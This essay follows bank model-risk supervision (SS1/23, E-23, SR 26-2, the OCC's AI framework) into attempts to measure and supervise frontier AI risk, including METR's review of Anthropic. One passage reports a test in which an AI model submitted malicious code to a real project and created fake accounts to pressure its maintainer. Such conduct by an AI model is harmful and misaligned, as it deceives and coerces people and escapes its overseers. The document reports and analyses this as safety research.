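In May 2023 the PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, published supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect a year later. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a new version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. Both supervisors kept the basic approach of SR 11-7, with an inventory of models, independent validation and closer attention to the most important ones. Neither asked banks for a capital figure covering all their model risk.

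| | SR 11-7 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | April 2011 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Applies to | US banks | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that use approved internal models for capital | Federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies |
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind |
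| Treatment of AI | Not mentioned | Covered by the general principles, with some specific points | Named in the definition of a model |

The PRA dealt with the problem of validators' standing partly by requiring each bank to assign overall responsibility for model risk management to a named senior manager, whom the PRA can hold to account under a separate legal regime. Personal accountability gives that manager a reason to listen to validators, but also to make sure that the files look complete. Banks also had to assess themselves against the PRA's principles before its statement took effect and plan how to fix any shortcomings.

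The PRA limited the burden on smaller banks by applying the statement only to firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. This rule is simple to administer, but a bank without that permission may still use a complicated model to decide whom to lend to. Canada's supervisor covers every institution and expects each to do more where its models pose more risk. This matches the requirements to the risk more closely, but again relies on examiners to accept a simpler process at a smaller institution.

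Both supervisors also adapted their guidance to AI. The PRA asked banks, when judging a model's complexity, to consider how easily they can explain its results and whether its data or design are biased. It did not write a separate principle for AI. It also drew attention to models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. Each adjustment may be too small to trigger a review, but after a hundred of them, a bank may be using a model that nobody has validated.

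Canada's supervisor included AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model, so a bank cannot exclude a system simply because it learned its rules from data. The supervisor also treats a model's autonomy as a factor in its risk rating. A system that recommends a loan to an officer would therefore usually need less scrutiny than one that approves the loan by itself.

The definitions matter most for systems that produce text. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise a business customer's accounts, and the summary leaves out a lawsuit. A loan officer relies on the summary and approves a bad loan. Because the summary is not a quantitative estimate, the bank could argue that SR 11-7 did not cover the system. That argument would be much harder under the British or Canadian definition. The US agencies expressly excluded generative AI from the guidance that replaced SR 11-7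 in April 2026.

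## 2026: SR 11-7 is replaced and generative AI is left out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance is 12 pages long and keeps the main ideas, but it covers fewer banks and models and is less demanding. It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking a series of actions on its own.

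### What changed for ordinary models

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, with simpler arrangements for small banks | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that produces estimates |
| Harm from models | Any adverse consequences | Adverse financial consequences |
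| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Role of the board | Ultimately responsible | Not mentioned |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies do not define "complex", but they exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This should save banks a good deal of unnecessary work, such as having an independent expert validate a spreadsheet that adds up a branch's costs. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk model ran in spreadsheets, but it would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory.

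However, a simple calculation can do as much harm as a complex one. In the earlier interest rate example, a few multiplications and a subtraction gave the estimated loss, and changing one assumption about deposits raised it from 8% of equity to 44%. A bank could argue that such a calculation is too simple to count as a model. That argument would have failed under SR 11-7, because the calculation uses financial theory to produce an estimate.

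The new definition of model risk is narrower too. Suppose a credit model rejects creditworthy applicants from one town. They may be unable to buy a home, while the bank loses a little interest income. If the bank has broken no law, most of this harm now falls outside the definition.

The $30 billion threshold responds to smaller banks' complaints, but the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual kinds of business. Silicon Valley Bank would have been far above the threshold.

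### Materiality, validation and independence

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want banks to match their effort to a model's "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, though the agencies generally consider a model riskier if a bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

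A bank might use the same method to estimate defaults on $40 billion of mortgages and on $50 million of boat loans. Both models may contain the same flaw, but the mortgage model needs thorough validation, while the bank may decide that the boat loan model is immaterial. It can then just keep that model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

Exposure measures how much depends on a model, but not how wrong the model might be. It therefore helps a bank rank its models but doesn't give it a figure for model risk. Exposure can also change quickly. JPMorgan's portfolio of credit derivatives roughly tripled in net size in the quarter when the bank approved its faulty model.

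The agencies still say that validation "generally occurs" before a bank first uses a model, but they now give an urgent business need as an example of a reason for using one earlier. They suggest that the bank then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and choose suitable controls, such as limits on its use. SR 11-7 had allowed temporary exceptions under similar controls, so the change is more in tone than in substance, but tone can matter when a business is pressing its reviewers. JPMorgan's investment office could easily have called its January 2012 deadline an urgent business need.

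The wording on independence is also softer. The agencies say good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience partly supports them, because its reviewers were independent of the traders and still did a poor job. But a separate reporting line protects a reviewer from a manager who would lose money if the model failed. A bank that merges its developers and validators needs another way to protect its reviewers.

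SR 11-7 repeatedly told banks what they "should" do, but SR 26-2 uses the word once, in the footnote about AI. Elsewhere the agencies describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks commonly do, and state that non-compliance with the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism.

The agencies kept effective challenge almost intact, including the expectation that reviewers have the standing to get a model changed. Validation still consists of outcomes analysis, ongoing monitoring and checks on conceptual soundness. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies now suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to a result.

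The agencies also kept the advice to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. They acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation but, as in 2011, do not ask banks to quantify it. They dropped the earlier remark that banks may choose to hold extra capital against this risk.

### The footnote on AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including the machine learning models that many banks use to detect fraud or assess borrowers. It can therefore cover one system but not another that a bank uses for the same decision, because they use different technology.

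SR 26-2 applies to a machine learning model that a bank trains on its past loans to estimate small firms' chances of default. If the bank replaces that model with a language model that reads each firm's accounts and correspondence, SR 26-2 no longer applies. The new system still produces the same kind of estimate for the same loans, probably with a shorter track record and a less transparent method.

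A system that combines the two is harder to classify. If the language model only extracts sales figures from the accounts and passes them to the older model, the older model stays in scope. Its validators would have to assess the quality of its input data, so they might catch some of the language model's mistakes.

The agencies had some reason to think the old guidance suited these systems poorly. Two months earlier, Sharma (2026), writing for GARP, an association of risk professionals, asked whether SR 11-7's definition of a model could accommodate systems that are dynamic, probabilistic and increasingly autonomous. A validator can usually rerun a conventional model of loan defaults and get the same result, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may change it after the bank has tested it. The article still described SR 11-7 as one of the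 few stable reference points for banks.

Novelty is a weak reason for leaving a system out altogether. The agencies say in the same guidance that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. By that reasoning, a new and complicated system needs more scrutiny than an old and simple one. The agencies could have stated general principles for AI and revised them as the technology changed.

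Banks that use generative AI still have obligations. The footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Existing laws and the prohibition on unsafe or unsound practices continue to apply.

A bank also cannot pass responsibility to its AI supplier. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers and other outside parties, and took comments until 16 November. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what these companies do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

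The OCC had previously given more specific advice. A booklet in its examination handbook said that some AI does not produce quantitative estimates and so might not be a model under the 2011 definition, but could still carry high risk. RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026) quotes the booklet's conclusion that "regardless of how AI is classified", a bank should manage it according to the risk of the function it supports. The OCC withdrew the booklet on the day it adopted SR 26-2.

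At the same time, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In early August, almost four months later, they had still not published a timeline, according to *SR 26-2 regulates your models, not your AI agents*, an article by the software vendor CIMCON. A request for information only collects comments, so even a prompt request would have left banks waiting for guidance.

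### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. It is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and covers uses such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The title is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

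The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank can therefore learn from the framework what an examiner may ask, but not which answers would be good enough.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

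| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
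| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge |

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to settle customers' disputes over card payments. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what an examiner might look for. Before deploying the agent, the bank may document what the agent is and isn't meant to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must step in. For example, the bank might let the agent refund up to $200 but not close an account.

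The bank also decides how closely people will supervise the agent. An employee can approve each refund before the agent pays it (a "human in the loop"), or monitor the agent and stop it if necessary (a "human on the loop"). If the agent handles 5,000 disputes a day and an employee needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 employees working eight hours each. The bank would then save little by using the agent. A human on the loop requires fewer staff, but the agent will pay some wrong refunds before anyone notices.

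For more consequential uses, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and carry on without it. And it may treat the agent's permissions as a security risk, because a fraudster who manipulates the agent can misuse whatever access it has.

### Ranking AI by what it could do

The OCC gives an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. It suggests that banks classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency they give the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Other relevant factors include whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and how much other systems depend on the AI.

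The OCC gives an example in which a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Yet SR 26-2 excludes rules-based software from its definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. The agent in this example could therefore fall outside the guidance that the OCC had issued seven months earlier.

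Classifying systems by consequence has a practical advantage, because a bank can usually see what an agent has permission to do, even if it cannot estimate how often the agent will make a mistake. A $200 cap on each refund limits the harm from a single mistake, but it offers less protection if the agent can repeat that mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it.

Performance monitoring shows that the chance of failure is much harder to estimate. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Average performance is fairly easy to measure. If staff check 300 of the agent's decisions at random and find six mistakes, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

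Rare failures need far more data. Suppose the bank tests the agent on 3,000 typical disputes and finds no serious failure. If p is the chance of a serious failure in each dispute, the highest value that fits this result at the 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

At 5,000 disputes a day, the bank could still have five serious failures a day. It would have to test about 15 million disputes without a failure to lower this limit to one failure every 1,000 days. Even then, the test would provide little evidence about how the agent handles fraudsters who choose their requests to trick it, or how it behaves after its supplier updates it.

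### No separate category and no total

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can create or increase risks in existing categories, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and banks are to manage those risks within each category. The OCC does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, or to add up AI risk across categories.

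This avoids the problem banks had in the 1990s, when operational risk was a catch-all category. A bad loan approved by an AI system is still a bad loan, and the bank's credit staff know more about bad loans than a new AI department would.

But splitting AI among the existing categories can hide a common cause of problems. A bank might use one supplier's language model to assess borrowers, screen payments for fraud and answer customers. If an update makes the model less reliable, the bank may have more bad loans, more fraud and more complaints in the same month, with a different department responsible for each. The framework partly addresses this by suggesting that banks consider how systems depend on each other and report concentrations to management. For ordinary models, SR 26-2 goes further and says that assessing their aggregate risk is sound practice.

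### Relief or retreat?

The OCC presents the year's changes as proportionate relief. According to its release, reposted by Compliance Alliance as *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the new guidance clarifies that a bank's model risk management should suit its size, complexity and risks. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter oversight where banks' use of AI carries little risk, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

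For conventional models, this description is fairly convincing. Small banks avoid work that did little for them, and larger banks keep most of the earlier principles.

It is less convincing for generative AI. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objected that regulators had removed AI from the guidance just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. Two weeks after the agencies issued SR 26-2, Bowman (2026) herself said that AI tools were evolving much sooner than many expected and their risks and benefits were now "more tangible and clear". She mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software.

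*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, took a position between the two. It agreed that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had slowed careful deployment and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but it argued that removing the framework without a replacement was dangerous. The OCC's November document fills part of the gap, but it is for the OCC's own examiners, and banks still have no equivalent.

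Some commentators thought the gap mattered less than it seemed. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, saw the agencies' flexibility as a response to fast-moving technology, not a retreat, and said that banks still had to face the risks. Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that supervisors had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the federal agencies had stopped short of issuing rules.

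Much of the record supports Harker. An examiner doesn't need a new rule to ask who can switch an agent off, or to watch the bank do it. Effective challenge applies to a language model as well as it does to a spreadsheet, if the bank has people who understand the system well enough to challenge it. But examiners also need to be able to act on what they find. At Silicon Valley Bank, they noted weaknesses for years before issuing a formal finding on the bank's interest rate risk.

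The rule the OCC and FDIC adopted in August makes such findings harder to issue. The agencies said it would direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Guidance on model risk is largely about process and documentation, because nobody has a reliable measure of the risk itself. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its refund agent may have trouble showing that this could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, especially before anything has gone wrong.

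In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners, warning that they could hinder the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State attorneys general had already urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

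State bank supervisors moved sooner than the OCC. In September their umbrella group published a playbook of questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. Each bank also has a federal supervisor, so a small bank with a new AI system may face detailed questions from its state examiner about a technology that the federal guidance does not cover.

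## 2024 to 2026: regulators of advanced AI face the same lack of numbers

Banks that use generative AI usually get it from one of a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies' most capable models could do harm far beyond banking, for example by helping criminals attack hospitals or power grids. To estimate how likely such harm is, regulators can use test scores, incident counts, experts' estimates and a few risk models that combine them. They have no record of past catastrophes to check any of these against.

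### What the figures measure

Test scores are the easiest to verify. In Cybench, an AI system tries to solve hacking puzzles from competitions, and in BountyBench it works on flaws in real software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone can measure the improvement by rerunning the tests. But a score doesn't show how many criminals will use a model, how often they will get past a real company's defences, or how much damage they will do.

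Most large developers build their safety policies on such tests. The company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a given dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself under these policies, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

Counts of incidents come closer to actual harm, but public databases rely heavily on news reports, so they have the same bias towards large events as the loss databases that the Boston Fed's economists had to correct. It is also unclear what to count. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it had found no evidence of real-world harm.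 A bank's loss database would leave out an event with no recorded cost, although such an event may be a better warning than many costly ones.

### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for stating directly how much risk from frontier AI (the most capable systems) is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point. At the time, the companies that had set limits defined them by what a model could do.

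Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled, since people care about harm rather than test scores, but harder to apply, because estimates of risk are unreliable. They therefore recommended that a company choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. If the estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. They also thought that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

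The Basel Committee did something similar in 2014, when it used loss models to write a formula that banks could apply without a model. In both cases the error in the estimate remains but is harder to see. If the estimate of the harm from a capability is ten times too low, the capability threshold will be set too high, and a developer could pass every test while creating ten times the risk the threshold was meant to allow.

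### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at the non-profit group SaferAI, tried to estimate the missing link for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by well-funded states. For each kind they calculated

expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attack 20 firms a year, that 5% of attacks succeed, and that each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, 25 firms, 8% and $250,000, the expected damage triples to $60 million, although no single factor has risen by more than 60%.

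To estimate how AI changes each factor, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts considered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, assuming that the criminals had an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed and revised their answers. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario.

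This was too slow to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges and multiplied them, much as banks simulated annual losses under the AMA. But the banks had fitted their distributions at least partly to recorded losses, while these distributions come from the estimates of experts or of a language model imitating them.

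AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase was much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the human experts' figure for the increase could be more than ten times the language model's. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four.

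In the two remaining scenarios, AI seemed to make the world slightly safer. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found another cause, familiar to anyone who had worked on the AMA. The language model often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one. Suppose an attack typically costs $1 million, but occasional disasters raise the average to $5 million. An estimator who keeps the typical cost and forgets the disasters will put the average at about $1 million, and AI will appear to have reduced the damage by 80%.

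The human experts had trouble too. One apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge all this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find out where they disagree. This is a reasonable use of a rough model. The AMA made it difficult, because a bank that revealed its doubts about a figure might have to hold more capital.

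The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), aims to produce statements of the form "there is an X% chance of more than $Y of damage in a year". Like estimating a quantile, this requires knowing the tail of the loss distribution, but the experts had given ranges around an average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately. Banks tried that with thousands of recorded losses and got answers that differed by a factor of ten.

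### Three thousand quiet years

The AMA failed partly because banks had too few large losses. For an AI catastrophe, the number so far is zero. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000 a year, and has only a record of quiet years to go on. The calculation is the same as for the refund agent's 3,000 disputes. If the years are independent, the regulator needs a run of n quiet years that would have had no more than a 5% chance of happening at a yearly risk of 0.001:

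0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years. Four quiet years rule out only a yearly chance above

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Pooling data, which helped banks, would improve the estimate for each AI developer but not the estimate of their combined risk. Five developers with four quiet years each provide 20 developer-years, which lowers the limit to about 14% a year for each of them. But the public cares whether any of the five causes a catastrophe, and the limit for that is 1 − 0.86^5, which is again 53%.

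Hardly anyone believes the true figure is near 53%, because people have other reasons for their views, but those reasons then determine most of the answer. An official who starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000 should still give the higher figure a 48% chance after four years without an incident. Someone who began with a strong opinion in either direction would also have little reason to change it.

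Engineers in industries such as nuclear power also have few disasters to learn from, so they estimate the chance of an accident by dividing it into steps that they can test one at a time. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that would all have to fail before a model did serious harm. If testers try to defeat each safeguard 29 times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the developer can estimate from these 87 tests that all three will fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts, instead of waiting 3,000 years for the evidence.

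The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If one attempt in 100 defeats all three, the true figure is at least ten times higher than the calculation suggests, and there is about a 42% chance that none of the 87 tests will reveal it. This could happen if the safeguards all rely on similar language models that the same trick can fool. An attacker who gets past one safeguard will also keep looking for a way past the others, whereas pumps in a power station fail by accident. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also per attempt, and a popular model may face thousands of attempts a day.

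### Methods, moving targets and motives

Even with plenty of data, an estimate can depend on the method. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent the autumn of 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. This is much easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe, because a developer produces new test scores all the time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based this partly on an index of benchmark scores that had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

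Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's range is much narrower than the twentyfold differences between banks' capital figures, and METR published it, which a bank would rarely have done. But even this imprecise estimate required privileged access, and it measures how fast models are improving, not how dangerous they are.

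The speed of AI progress is itself a difficulty. If METR is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. During an eleven-week review, models would then change as much as they used to in 22 weeks. This is a bigger problem than the closed subprime business that distorted banks' loss data. Criminals change their methods too. Murray and colleagues note that a ransomware group called Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, and that data more than a year old may no longer describe the situation. Their models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response.

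A developer that estimates its own risk has a reason to prefer a low figure, as does a bank that calculates its own capital. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but, based on other evidence that had appeared since, agreed that the risk was very low.

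Anthropic's miscount looks like an honest mistake. But people check a result less carefully when they like it, as JPMorgan's reviewers did when a new model halved the investment office's reported risk. In this case, an outsider checked the count and published the disagreement.

### Checking the developer instead of the number

If regulators cannot trust a figure for the risk, they can examine how a developer manages it, as US supervisors did with model risk. Most parts of SR 11-7 now have some counterpart at AI developers.

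| Practice at banks | Nearest counterpart at AI developers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of all models | Reports to the EU on advanced models on the market | Models used only inside the company |
| Independent validation | Outside tests and reviews of risk reports | No general right to see the evidence |
| Effective challenge | Reviewers who publish their disagreements | No power to change a decision |
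| Internal audit | Safety teams and board reviews under a White House accord | Companies set their own standards |
| Government examiners | The EU's AI Office, and a federal review process in the US | Short experience and, in the US, unpublished rules |

The European arrangements have the firmest legal basis. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. A developer that signs it agrees to identify how its model could cause serious harm, test for this, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and report the results and any serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Outside evaluators should normally test the model too.

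Under the code, developers are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate in numbers, as a score or in words. In this respect the code is closer to SR 11-7 than to the AMA. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer that breaks the law, so it has more power than the banking agencies had under their guidance alone. But each developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk, and AI Office staff have to judge whether those levels are strict enough.

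An inventory matters because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The scores of its internal models make that argument untenable. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A regulator who hears about a model only when it goes on sale would have missed the evidence from those internal scores.

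### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the closest thing so far to a bank examination of an AI developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

Under SR 11-7, reviewers' ability to offer effective challenge depended on their incentives, competence and influence. METR did fairly well on incentives. It took no money from Anthropic, although it did use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions might make it harder to get access next time. Bank examiners don't have this worry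 because banks cannot refuse them access.

METR's influence is harder to assess. Its criticism of the February report led Anthropic to prepare a revised version, but a changed decision about a model would be stronger evidence of influence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold in its safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two positions had moved closer together, but an outsider can't tell how much the review contributed.

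Anthropic also kept control over what METR could look at and publish. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason may well be sound. If the evidence shows how to build better models faster, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. Examiners' findings about banks are also confidential, but the agency that holds them can order a bank to change. METR can only publish an opinion, and Anthropic removed much of the support for that opinion after sharing the evidence with METR. In return, Anthropic let METR say what kinds of evidence it had seen and could not describe, so readers know where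 they are relying on METR's word.

### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its commitments had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

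No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, since the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to be audited against. JPMorgan's faulty model had an independent review too, but nobody made sure that the review was thorough. The accord could lead to something better, but hiring an auditor is the easiest part to verify and the weakest evidence of the audit's quality.

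A company could make its commitments more meaningful through internal audit, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the choices. Internal auditors might examine a model's dangerous capabilities, the security of the systems around it, or whether the board and safety committees can actually stop a release. They might be employees, outside specialists or a mixture, and work once a year or continuously. An AI developer would probably need to keep its auditors separate from its testers, as supervisors asked banks to do in SR 11-7, because an auditor who helped design a test is less likely to notice its flaws.

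### Who wants bank-style supervision, and who doesn't

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for something closer to resident examiners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and he committed Anthropic to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the law to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and to limit the speed of development. The proposal goes beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which the company had asked for at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

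Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the fullest argument for copying bank supervision itself. He proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public officials could then read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff at any level, without first having to suspect wrongdoing. They would have discretion over how to use what they learned. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

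Wills argues mainly from uncertainty. A detailed rule written now may be useless in a year, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a government may not want to restrict developers much yet. In the meantime, supervisors could learn about the technology and be ready to act. The argument is attractive when regulators lack numbers because it doesn't depend on measuring the risk.

Wills also lists the drawbacks. Supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially those that can offer them much higher salaries. They may use their discretion arbitrarily or hold up useful products, and companies may not know how to comply. The secrets they collect would make them a target for hackers. Wills thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable. The banking record also gives some support to these concerns. Banks complained for years that examiners treated guidance as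 binding, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had plenty of discretion but used it too late.

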